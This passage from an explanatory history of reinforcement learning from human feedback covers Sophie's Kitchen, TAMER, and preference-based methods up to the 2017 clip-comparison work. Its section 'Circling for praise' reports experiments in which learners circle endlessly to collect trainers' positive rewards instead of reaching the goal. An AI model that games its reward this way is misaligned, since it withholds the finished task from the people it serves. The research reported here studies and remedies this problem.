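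Both projects assumed a trainer with good timing, who rewards only what the learner has just done. Cobot treated every response as feedback on something it had already done. AIBO's trainer also had to plan, building up a complex action from simpler ones and rewarding each one along the way. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, objected that researchers had mostly designed such systems by intuition and seldom tested them with ordinary people.

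### A robot that learns to bake

Andrea Thomaz, then a doctoral student at the Media Lab, and her supervisor Cynthia Breazeal built a computer game to find out how untrained people use a reward button. In the game, a robot called Sophie stands in a kitchen between a shelf, a table and an oven. She can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. She can hold only one object at a time. To bake a cake, she has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. One solution Thomaz lists takes 28 actions.

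According to Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, the game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, are disasters, and Sophie loses 1 point and goes back to the start. Every other step that doesn't finish the cake subtracts 0.04 points, which encourages short solutions.

Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s. After an action that brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the update is

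new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here 0.3 is the learning rate and 0.75 the discount factor. Sophie tends to choose actions with high values.

Players could reward Sophie but could not tell her what to do. They dragged the mouse up to draw a green bar or down to draw a red one, and the bar's length set a reward between −1 and 1. Sophie paused briefly after each action but did not wait for a reward. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, the program added the human reward to the game's own reward and maximised the discounted total.

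Players could also click on an object before drawing the bar, to show that the reward was about that object. The program ignored this information. Thomaz and Breazeal included the option only to learn what people were trying to say.

Eighteen people from the campus community played the game, and their pay depended partly on how well Sophie could bake afterwards. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were probably more expert than the public. All but one taught her the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some results come from only the 13 people who finished.

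### Rewards for the next action

For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the object Sophie had just handled. If players had used these rewards as the instructions described, nearly all would have been about that object. In interviews, many players said they had used object rewards to show Sophie which object to use next.

To rule out other explanations, Thomaz looked at cases where Sophie was facing the shelf and a player gave a positive reward to the empty bowl or tray on it. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with the object, so the reward made sense only as advice to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards. Some players told the interviewer they had never understood what object rewards did, so a few of these rewards may have been experiments, but confusion alone is unlikely to have led so many people to reward the objects Sophie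 needed next.

The damage such a reward can do follows from the update rule. Suppose all values start at zero and, for simplicity, ignore the penalty of 0.04 per step. Sophie picks up the eggs and puts them back on the shelf. The player, who wants her to take the bowl first, clicks on the bowl and gives it a reward of 1. Q-learning credits the reward to the last action, which was putting the eggs back:

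0 + 0.3 × [1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0] = 0.3

Picking up the bowl still has a value of 0. If Sophie happens to pick up the eggs again, she reaches a state in which her best action is now worth 0.3, so the value of picking them up rises as well:

0 + 0.3 × [0 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0] = 0.0675

Sophie now prefers the eggs to the bowl, and once she is holding them she prefers to put them back. The player meant the early reward as a request for the bowl, but it taught her to play with the eggs. A patient player can fix this by rewarding Sophie when she does take the bowl, but that takes time, and another early reward can cause the same problem elsewhere.

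Q-learning treats the reward as a measurement of how good the last step was. This is correct when the reward is calculated from the rules of a game, but a person may use a reward to communicate something else. In Sophie's Kitchen, the same green bar could be praise for the last action or advice about the next one, so the learner has to interpret the reward before it can learn what the person intended.

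Players adapted to the program. Many tried object rewards early in the session, correctly concluded just from watching Sophie that they didn't work, and stopped using them.

### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) concluded that the learner should have a separate channel for guidance, show more of what it was about to do, and react to its errors. For guidance, they let players put a yellow square on an object with the right mouse button. Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If the player marked an object in that time, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved it, regardless of their values. The green and red bars worked as before, except that players could no longer attach them to objects.

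Eleven people played this version. Thomaz compared their sessions with those of 17 players who could only give rewards.

| Average per player | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 28.5 | 14.6 | −49% |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | −55% |
| Failed trials | 18.9 | 11.8 | −38% |
| Failed trials before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | −41% |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | −50% |

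All five differences were statistically significant. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the expected direction, but the differences would also be significant in stricter two-tailed tests.

The statistics can't show that guidance caused the differences, because Thomaz recruited the guidance players separately instead of assigning people to the two versions at random. The 17 others were apparently the successful players from the first study. They had different instructions and could give object rewards, which wasted their effort and could mislead Sophie. The new version also gave players an extra pause before every action. Any of these could explain part of the improvement.

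Some of it may also reflect the players' confidence, since they trained Sophie until they thought she could bake alone. Subtracting failed trials from all trials leaves about ten per player without guidance and about three with it, and most of these were presumably finished cakes. Players who had steered Sophie through the recipe may have been satisfied sooner.

Thomaz also trained 20 Sophies herself, ten with guidance and ten without, on a slightly shorter task. She gave one reward after every action in both cases. Guidance reduced the number of trials by 30%, from 6.4 to 4.5, and the number of actions by 39%. This comparison avoids the recruitment problem, though she knew which result she hoped for. Together with the size of the differences in the table, it makes a real benefit likely, but 49% and 55% are poor estimates of its size.

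A benefit would not be surprising, since the yellow square conveys a lot of information. When Sophie faces the shelf with empty hands, the only action that involves the bowl is picking it up, so marking the bowl chooses her next move. Because players in the second study were partly demonstrating the task, the experiment doesn't separate the value of this extra information from the value of keeping advice out of the reward.

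Knox, Breazeal and Stone later tried the same remedy on a different system, TAMER, which learns to predict its trainer's rewards. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012), they added two buttons so that trainers could respond separately to what the learner seemed about to do.

### Why a punishment is not a negative reward

In the first study, 69.8% of an average player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still acting almost at random. This was evidence against Thomaz and Breazeal's initial assumption that players gave more praise because Sophie was improving.

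Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations. Players may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child, and some said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. After a reward of −1, the value of the last action falls by about 0.3, but Sophie stays where she is and goes on to something else, so a player who punishes her for picking up the wrong object sees her still holding it.

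Either way, the bias undermines the design of the reward. Players gave about 0.77 rewards per action. If all of these had been full-sized and 70% positive, the average action would have earned about 0.3, more than seven times the 0.04 penalty that was supposed to make Sophie hurry. Real rewards were often smaller, but even at a quarter of that size they would outweigh the penalty, so a learner that maximises total reward gains little by finishing a task while people keep encouraging it.

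Giving trainers a separate way to encourage the learner seems to reduce the problem. In a 2008 paper, Thomaz and Breazeal gave trainers a button just for motivating the learner. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, reports that trainers then used the ordinary reward less often for encouragement and that the learner performed better.

Thomaz made Sophie respond to punishment immediately. Praise means that the learner's last action was good, but Thomaz argued that punishment can mean both that the action was bad and that the learner should now do something about the result. In the new version, a reward below −0.25 lowered the action's value as usual and also made Sophie reverse the action if she could. She put down what she had picked up, or turned back the way she had come. She could not undo actions that used one object on another, such as adding eggs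 to batter.

She tested this online with 97 people, and the website randomly assigned each person to one of the two versions. The task was shorter, without the bowl and spoon.

| Average per player | Standard | With reversal | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed trials | 6.9 | 4.4 | < 0.001 |
| Failed trials before the first success | 6.4 | 3.9 | < 0.001 |
| Different states visited | 48 | 42 | 0.01 |
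| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | 0.01 |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 | 0.095 |

This is stronger evidence than the guidance study because of the random assignment and larger sample. The clearest benefit was fewer disasters, which would matter most for a physical robot that can break. The reduction in total actions was small and could be due to chance.

Sometimes a learner should respond to negative feedback by keeping its work instead of reversing it. Thomaz also worked with Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learned tasks such as switching on a set of buttons by following spoken instructions. When Leonardo tried a task and its teacher said "not quite", it kept what it had done so far and waited for her to lead it through the remaining steps. Undoing everything would have thrown away a nearly complete attempt. Thomaz thought that a good learner would need both responses. Choosing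 between them requires some idea of what the person is objecting to, which a reward of −1 doesn't provide.

### Showing the trainer what the learner doesn't know

Trainers can only send useful messages if they know what the learner needs, so Thomaz made Sophie show this with her gaze. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object of each action that she rated among the best, so the trainer could see whether she had one clear favourite or was undecided between several.

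In another randomized online test, Thomaz compared players who could see this gaze with players who could give guidance but saw no gaze. The share of guidance given when Sophie had three or more equally good options was 36% without gaze and 48% with it. The share given when she had three or fewer, and needed less help, fell from 85% to 79%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because both include cases with exactly three options.) The one-tailed p-values were 0.027 and 0.015, respectively. In a two-tailed test, the increase from 36% to 48% would narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

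A simpler explanation than gaze is that players had more time to give guidance when Sophie was uncertain, because looking at four objects takes four seconds. In the version without gaze, she always waited the same length of time. A version where Sophie looked straight ahead but paused longer when uncertain would have separated the two effects. The test also measured when people gave guidance, not whether Sophie learned faster.

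An experiment with the robot Leonardo supports the general idea. People taught it the names of buttons, and in one condition it showed with its eyes and gestures what it was attending to. Among sessions with at least two errors, naming the buttons took 65 seconds on average with these cues and 250 seconds without them. In the video recordings, teachers who pointed at the blue button and saw the robot still looking at the red one often just named the red one instead, which suggests why the cues saved time.

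### What silence means

The number of rewards Sophie's players gave per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. Thomaz and Breazeal had expected players to give fewer rewards as it went on, because Isbell and colleagues had suggested that Cobot's users stopped rewarding it once they were satisfied. In interviews, many players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. They took a while to notice Sophie's progress because it became visible mostly when she started again after a failure. Q-learning would have benefited more from early rewards.

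The two results don't necessarily conflict. A session with Sophie lasted about half an hour and had a definite goal, while Cobot's users interacted with it over five months. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020), a survey, describes declining feedback as the general tendency. The sessions with Sophie suggest that trainers may also stay silent because they aren't yet convinced that rewards do anything.

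Cederborg, Grover, Thomaz and Charles Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, later studied silence directly. They asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded games of Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, the volunteers pressed neither key for 30% of the actions.

The learner in this study did not add the judgements to its reward. It used a method called policy shaping, which treats each judgement as fallible evidence about whether an action was the right choice. If d is the number of positive judgements of an action in a given state minus the number of negative ones, the probability that the action is good is

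Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

where C is the chance that a single judgement is correct. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7. One positive judgement then gives a probability of 70%, two give 84%, and one negative judgement gives 30%. The program multiplies this by the probability that Q-learning assigns to the action and rescales the results. Praise can make an action more likely but never becomes something to collect, so encouragement gives the learner no reason to delay the end of a game.

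With no judgement, d is 0 and the probability is 50%, so silence has no effect. The researchers also tried counting each silence as a positive or a negative judgement. Counting it as positive produced better play on both game boards they tested, even when they had told the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

Telling people that silence would count as approval backfired. On one board, learners trained with these volunteers' judgements averaged 371 points, compared with 413 for learners whose volunteers were told nothing about silence and 354 for learners without a teacher. One possible reason is that people already tend to stay silent about acceptable actions, and an explicit rule disrupts this useful habit.

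The recordings may also explain much of the advantage of reading silence as approval. The researchers had played the games themselves, and reasonably well. When they labelled every action in the recordings as good, without using the volunteers' judgements, the learner did better than when they labelled every action as bad. Approval was therefore a sensible default for these games whatever the volunteers meant by their silence, but it could do harm in games full of blunders. The recordings also could not improve in response to the volunteers' judgements, so the experiment provides little evidence about trainers who fall silent because the learner has understood. Cederborg and colleagues suspected that the best interpretation differs between teachers, and proposed that a learner should work it out for each of them.

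## TAMER: learning to predict a trainer's reward, 2008-2010

In *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", 2008), Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin fitted a model that predicts the reward a trainer would give for each action. Their program took the action with the highest prediction. They treated the trainer's rewards as data about her opinions, whereas Sophie's program tried to collect as much reward from its players as possible. Stone had also worked on Cobot, which built no model to predict rewards.

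### The algorithm

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out the general version. The program begins with an untrained reward model, written Ĥ, and an empty record of its last action. It then repeats these steps:

1. Add up the reward h that the trainer has given since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, subtract the reward that the model predicts for the last action. The difference is the error.
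3. Adjust the model to make this error smaller.
4. Observe the current state s.
5. Calculate Ĥ(s, a) for every available action a, and pick the action with the highest value.
6. Record the features of this state and action, for use in step 2 next time.
7. Take the action and wait for the next step.

Any supervised learner that can update a little at a time will do for the model. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features. After each reward, the weight w of a feature with value f changes to

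new w = w + α × (h − predicted reward) × f

where α is the learning rate.

Their first task was Tetris, a game in which pieces made of four blocks fall into a grid. Every completed row, or line, disappears, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. The program chose where each piece would land. Its features measured how a placement would change the board, such as the column heights and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them).

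Suppose all the weights are zero and α is 0.1. The program places a piece that creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one row, and the trainer gives a reward of −1. The error is −1, so the weight for holes becomes −0.2 and the weight for height becomes −0.1. For the next piece, one placement would create a hole (predicted reward −0.2) and another would raise the tallest column by one row (predicted reward −0.1). The program picks the second, although the trainer has never judged either placement.

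Because of the condition in step 2, the model does not change when the trainer is silent. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer might not be paying attention, or might have stopped because she was satisfied. The program can keep playing without her, using the model she has trained.

The program never tries an action just to find out what happens. Knox and Stone found that their tasks didn't require such exploration, because when a trainer keeps punishing a bad action, its predicted reward eventually falls below that of another action, which the program then tries. This doesn't help the program find a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

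### Why only the next reward counts

Sophie's program and TD-Gammon both estimated future rewards. TAMER predicts only the next one, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) justified this with an example from checkers. A trainer who sees that a move will lead to trouble later may punish it even if it loses no pieces. Her reward then already includes the long-term consequences that a temporal-difference learner would need many games to discover. On this view, a person's reward resembles a long-term value more than an immediate reward, and predicting it is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

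The model doesn't have to predict the rewards exactly, either, as long as the best action in each state gets the highest prediction.

TAMER's drawback is that it depends on the trainer's foresight. If she approves of a move that loses the game ten moves later, TAMER learns to make that move and has no way to learn from the loss. She also has to judge individual actions, because she can't reward the program only for reaching the goal and leave it to work out how to get there.

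Knox and colleagues also expected trainers to raise their standards as the program improved, as animal trainers do, so an action praised early in training might later earn no praise. They had not tested this, and their main evidence was the fall in feedback to Cobot, which has other possible explanations. As a precaution, they recommended models that give recent rewards more weight. They found that TAMER learned almost nothing when it predicted reward from the state alone, without the action. A trainer would then have had to put all the states in the right order, which is much harder than showing which action is best in each.

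### Spreading a late reward over recent actions

A Tetris program that places less than one piece per second gives the trainer time to judge each placement. In faster tasks, the program has taken several more actions by the time she presses a key. In the mountain-car task, for example, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the car acted about every 150 milliseconds.

Knox and Stone assumed that each press was about a single step, and gave every recent step a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the one. To get these probabilities, they chose a distribution f(x) over the trainer's delay x. If a step began t seconds before the press and ended t′ seconds before it, then

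credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t′ to t

and the shares add up to 1. They suggested a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow responses, based on a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley of how quickly people respond in visual searches. For mountain car, they used a simpler distribution in which every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely.

The table shows how TAMER divides the credit over the last four steps when the trainer presses the reward key just as a step ends. The car's actions are made up.

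| Time before the press | Action | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | Left | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | Right | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | Right | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | Left | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The program multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds them up and treats the result as one action. If the only features are "left" and "right", this combined action is 0.375 left and 0.625 right. With weights of zero, a reward of 1 and α at 0.1, the weight for right rises by 0.0625 and the weight for left by 0.0375. If the trainer meant only one of these steps, some of the credit goes to the wrong action. Over many presses, actions that she consistently likes should still end up with higher predicted rewards. The actual features also included the car's position and speed, so the program could learn that accelerating left is good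 in one place and bad in another.

All the credit goes to past actions, even though Sophie's players had also used rewards to suggest the next one.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone revised the method so that each step becomes one training example, labelled with the sum of its shares of all the rewards. If the trainer in the example presses again one step later, the second reward adds 0.375 to the step that first received 0.25, for a total of 0.625. Two quick presses therefore count as stronger approval than one. In some later experiments the program also learned from steps that received no reward, which it labelled zero, so the trainer's silence also affected what it learned.

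### Tetris: fast learning and a low ceiling

Five of the nine people who trained the Tetris program knew artificial intelligence well, and the other four had no background in computer science. An experimenter read them instructions but told them nothing about the features or the algorithm. The trainers used two keys to give rewards and punishments, and tried to get the program to clear as many lines per game as possible. Each person practised on two programs before training the one whose results counted.

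By its third game, the average program cleared about 66 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a trainer.

| Learner | Lines in game 3 | Lines per game at its best | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.9 | 65.9 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
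| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines per game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program's play further. Some of the much better programs used the same kind of weighted sum of features, so the features alone can't explain why TAMER's play didn't get better than it did. Knox and Stone suspected that the small, constant-sized updates limited it. They also suggested that a weighted sum might be able to represent an excellent way of playing but not predict a person's rewards.

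In the comparison of learning speed, the count of three games leaves out the trainers' practice. The zero for policy iteration is also doubtful, since Knox and Stone reported elsewhere that this method started from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines a game. Nine trainers are also few for a game with so much luck, in which one program cleared 809 lines in a single game. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reported mixed success for a later group of 27 trainers, eight of whom trained programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game. These problems don't erase TAMER's large early lead, but 66 lines is a poor guide to what any one trainer could expect.

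### Mountain car: a smaller advantage

Nineteen people trained the mountain-car program. Each trained three cars for 20 attempts, and the first car was practice. The task's own reward, which TAMER never received, was −1 for every step until the car reached the goal. Trainers knew that they should minimise the time.

Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa, a standard temporal-difference method that learned only from the task's reward. They tuned one version of Sarsa to perform as well as possible over three attempts and another over 20. On average, the TAMER cars consistently beat the version tuned for three attempts. They beat the version tuned for 20 only on the first five attempts, after which the two did about equally well. TAMER still had the best total over all 20 attempts.

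Performance depended a good deal on the trainer. The five best trainers' cars consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while the five worst trainers' cars did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15. The results don't show the advantage Sarsa gained from fifty or more rounds of tuning trials, which would be impractical with a real car.

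### Adding the task's own reward

TAMER learned quickly but then stopped improving, and other learners that started slowly often ended up better. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried to combine TAMER's fast start with the other learners' better final performance. They used reward models from two of the mountain-car trainers, one typical and one the best of the 19, to help Sarsa learn from the task's reward. They tested eight ways of doing this with each model over 500 attempts. The table compares each method's total reward with that of Sarsa alone.

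| Use of the predicted human reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Add it to the values only when choosing an action | Best with both models |
| Let TAMER choose the action some of the time | Second best |
| Add it to the task's reward | Better than Sarsa |
| Add it to the values at all times, including during updates | Better than Sarsa |
| Use it as the starting point for the values | Small, unreliable gain |
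| Give extra reward for reaching states with higher predictions | Little effect |
| Offer TAMER's choice as an additional action | Better with the best trainer's model, worse with the typical one |
| Use it as an additional feature | Worse than Sarsa |

With the most successful method, the program picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

where Q is the value that Sarsa has learned from the task's reward. The number β shrinks by 2% after each attempt, so after 100 attempts the trainer's model has only 13% of its original influence. The trainer steers the early attempts, but what the program learns from them depends only on the task's reward. Her mistakes can slow it down without permanently changing its goal.

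These results depended on the starting values. Sarsa by itself did best when all its values started at 0, which was optimistic because even a good driver needed about 120 steps and so earned about −120. But with the trainer's help, the program mostly tried good actions, and their values fell towards their true levels. The bad actions kept their starting value of 0 and began to look better. Starting every value at about −120 prevented this.

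In 2012 Knox and Stone retested the four successful methods on mountain car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The two methods that affected only the choice of actions again did best. Adding the predicted reward to the task's reward made no significant difference to pole balancing. Sophie's program had used its players' rewards in a similar way. Knox and Stone concluded that a trainer's reward should guide what the program tries but not alter its estimates of value.

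They also let a trainer step in while the program was already learning. Her influence grew in situations where she had recently given feedback and faded elsewhere. This method beat Sarsa in all their tests, but one of the researchers did the training and there were only three runs per condition, too few for statistical significance.

### Circling for praise

By 2014 Knox and Stone had a stronger argument for looking only at the next reward. They counted the rewards that 46 people had given in Tetris and mountain car, and found that 45 gave more praise than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris programs were very poor gave more praise.

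This is harmless if the program compares only the next rewards. It causes trouble if the program adds up rewards over a long future and the task ends at a goal. Suppose a robot is ten steps from its goal. The trainer gives 1 for each step in the right direction, and an average of 0.5 per step if the robot walks in a circle, because some parts of the circle look like progress. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

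0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

while walking to the goal is worth only about 9.6, because the rewards stop there. The robot does best by never arriving. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling is worth 5 and finishing is worth 6.5, so it goes to the goal. Knox and Stone called this the problem of positive circuits.

They first tested it with the reward models from the 19 mountain-car trainers. A program learned from each model for 4,000 attempts, using various discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. The programs that failed to reach the goal generally earned more predicted human reward than those that succeeded. However, these trainers had trained a program that looked only at the next reward, and might have trained a more far-sighted one differently.

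A second experiment let people train the far-sighted program directly. Volunteers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The program, VI-TAMER, learned a model of the trainer's reward as before, but then used it to work out the best long-term plan, which it updated about 40 times per step. Each volunteer trained a version with one of five discount factors, chosen at random.

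The robots did worse as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was highly significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one circle with a positive total. Volunteers adapted, and most of those whose robots had discount factors of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise. One volunteer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of all the volunteers who mostly punished still created a circle with a positive total.

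Making every reward negative would stop the robot from circling, but it would then rush to end the task, even badly. Knox and Stone instead removed the ending by returning the robot to the start whenever it reached the water and counting later rewards as part of the same future. In the example above, a robot that starts ten steps from the goal can now earn 1 per step indefinitely, which is worth 100, while circling is still worth 50.

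Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with this change and 107 volunteers. The success rate no longer fell as the discount factor rose, except at exactly 1, where the total future reward has no limit. It was highest at 0.99. Robots with high discount factors had also learned more about the goal itself. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training, 9 of the 19 successful robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the water, but none of those with discount factors below 0.9 did.

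The remedy worked well only when the program could update its plan for the whole maze, which is impossible in large tasks. A version that concentrated on squares near the robot took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the version that updated the whole maze. Because most rewards were positive, the program rated squares it had already considered above those it had not, so the robot tended to stay where it was. Knox and Stone therefore recommended using only near-term rewards in practical applications, and left far-sighted learning for further research.

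A better optimiser can also make things worse. Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze and again let the task end at the water or the pit. The program that planned less thoroughly now reached the water more often than the one that planned well, probably because it was less likely to find the circles.

### How TAMER differs from today's RLHF

Like RLHF, TAMER fits a reward model to people's judgements. But its trainer rates each action separately, and the model learns to predict those ratings. Most reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons, which leave the zero point of the scores undetermined. The zero point matters much more for a robot that can collect a reward at every step than for a chatbot that receives one score for a complete answer. In the example, subtracting 0.6 from each of the robot's rewards would make circling unattractive.

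TAMER also updates its model after every reward, so the trainer sees the effect on the agent's next few actions and can respond. In the 2012 experiments, training sessions for mountain car took about eight minutes. In RLHF, people usually compare finished samples, and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores with nobody watching. People don't see the effect of a mistake in the reward model until they compare the next batch.

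The original TAMER did not optimise reward over the long run, and in 2008 Knox and Stone wrote that it should not be seen as a reinforcement learning algorithm. RLHF uses reinforcement learning to raise the score of a whole answer, which the chatbot produces through hundreds of choices that nobody has judged individually. People have less to judge, but the algorithm again has to work out which choices affected the score, which is known as the credit assignment problem. VI-TAMER is closer to RLHF in that it also optimises a learned reward over many steps.

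## Comparing whole behaviours: from 2011 to the 2017 experiments

TAMER's trainers rated one action at a time. In 2011, two research groups instead trained reinforcement learners on comparisons and presented their methods at the same conference. One group compared actions, and the other compared whole runs of behaviour.

### Comparing actions without made-up numbers

In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues objected that designers often have to invent rewards. In a simulation of chemotherapy, earlier researchers had needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death, to reward a program for shrinking tumours without poisoning patients. Those researchers themselves reported that such numbers strongly influenced the results.

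Cheng and colleagues started from an existing method that tries out every action in a state by simulation. The program takes the action, follows its current policy from there, and averages the results of several such roll-outs. The existing method learned from a state only if one action clearly beat all the others, while their method used every pair with a clear winner. If actions A and B are equally good and both clearly beat C, the existing method learns nothing from that state, but theirs learns that A and B each beat C.

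The program learned from these pairs to rank the actions in any state. It trained a separate model for each pair of actions, so five actions needed ten models, and it ranked the actions by adding up the models' votes. On two standard control problems, the older method succeeded less often as the number of available actions rose from 3 to 17, while the new method's success rate stayed steady.

For chemotherapy, the program chose one of four doses each month for six months. Cheng and colleagues counted one treatment as better than another if the patient survived only under the first. If the patient survived under both, the better treatment had to be at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise the program recorded no preference. They tested the learned policy on 200 simulated patients, and no random mixture of fixed doses could have beaten it on both measures.

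The simulator, not a person, supplied every comparison in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues mentioned that an expert could say which of two actions would have been better, as Tesauro had done for his backgammon networks. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a comparison of actions holds only for the state in which it was made, and that comparisons of whole stretches of behaviour have become the most common type.

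### Ranking whole runs

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) set out to train robots without a simulator. Their motivating case was a swarm, where the goal is set for the group and nobody knows what reward a single robot should get or how to demonstrate its part. An expert can still watch a robot and say whether it did better than before. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot then updates its estimate of what the expert likes and uses that estimate to find another policy to demonstrate. Akrour and colleagues tried this on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

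A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) improved the choice of demonstrations in *APRIL*. The robot groups similar sensor and motor readings into kinds of situation and describes each run by the share of time spent in each kind. A run's score is a weighted sum of these shares. The program looks for small weights under which each preferred run scores higher than the other by a fixed margin, with a penalty for exceptions. This gives scores without using the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model.

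Many sets of weights may fit the expert's answers, and APRIL takes this uncertainty into account when choosing which run to demonstrate next. Suppose two sets fit equally well, and the best run so far scores 5 under both. Run A would score 5.5 under both, while run B would score 9 under one and 1 under the other. APRIL chooses B, even though A has the higher average. The expert will say whether B beats the current best, so the robot ends up with a run that scores either 9 or 5, an average of 7, compared with 5.5 if it demonstrates A. APRIL has to approximate this calculation because there are far too many possible weights to average over.

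Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on mountain car and on a 12-month version of the chemotherapy problem, using a fixed rule in place of the expert. APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had received an expert demonstration at the start. That is impressively few, but the rule's answers were always decisive and consistent. For chemotherapy, the rule preferred the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity, which fixed the trade-off that Cheng and colleagues had tried to leave open.

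An expert who compares whole runs has to watch them in full, and may like a run only for some part of it. Akrour and colleagues suggested that future work could learn from preferences about fragments of runs.

### Short runs from the same starting point

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had an expert compare two short fragments of behaviour that began in the same state. Most fragments were 10 to 20 steps long. Those from a bicycle simulator with very fine time steps were 300 steps long, which was still only a few seconds of riding.

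Their program tried to learn the policy the expert had in mind, without a reward function. It assumed that the expert prefers whichever run is closer to what this target policy would have done from the same start. If d₁ and d₂ are the average distances of the two runs from the target's behaviour, then

P(run 1 preferred) = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ)

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that point and σ sets how often the expert errs. With distances of 2 and 3 and σ at 1, the expert picks the closer run 84% of the time. This is Thurstone's bell curve again. Wilson and colleagues took it from Chu and Ghahramani's 2005 paper on preference learning.

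The program kept a range of plausible target policies and used it to choose questions. One method drew two policies from the range and asked about a starting state where they would behave differently. A slower method compared many possible questions and picked the one whose answer had the largest expected effect on its estimate of the target policy. In mountain car, 50 questions chosen by the slower method did as well as more than 500 random ones. The advantage over random questions was also large in balancing a pole, but small for the bicycle and for a swinging two-part robot, which needed only about 25 random questions.

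The expert was again a program with a hand-designed target policy. It answered according to the same formula the learner assumed, so the experiments could not show whether people judge this way. The formula also cannot rate any run above the target, so a cleverer way of driving up the hill would count as a mistake.

### Learning a reward from clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended learning from human comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Deep reinforcement learning often needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people can watch in full. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore trained a reward model on people's choices between short video clips and used it to score the rest of the experience.

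| Study | Items compared | What the program learned | Choice of comparisons | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2011 | Two actions in one state | A ranking of actions | All pairs with a clear winner | Simulated outcomes |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | A new run and the best so far | A score for whole runs | Highest expected score after the answer | A fixed rule |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Two short runs from one start | The expert's target policy | Disagreement or expected change in beliefs | A program with a target policy |
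| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two clips of 1 to 2 seconds | A reward for each step | Disagreement among reward models | People, with simulated judges for comparison |

Their system ran three processes in parallel:

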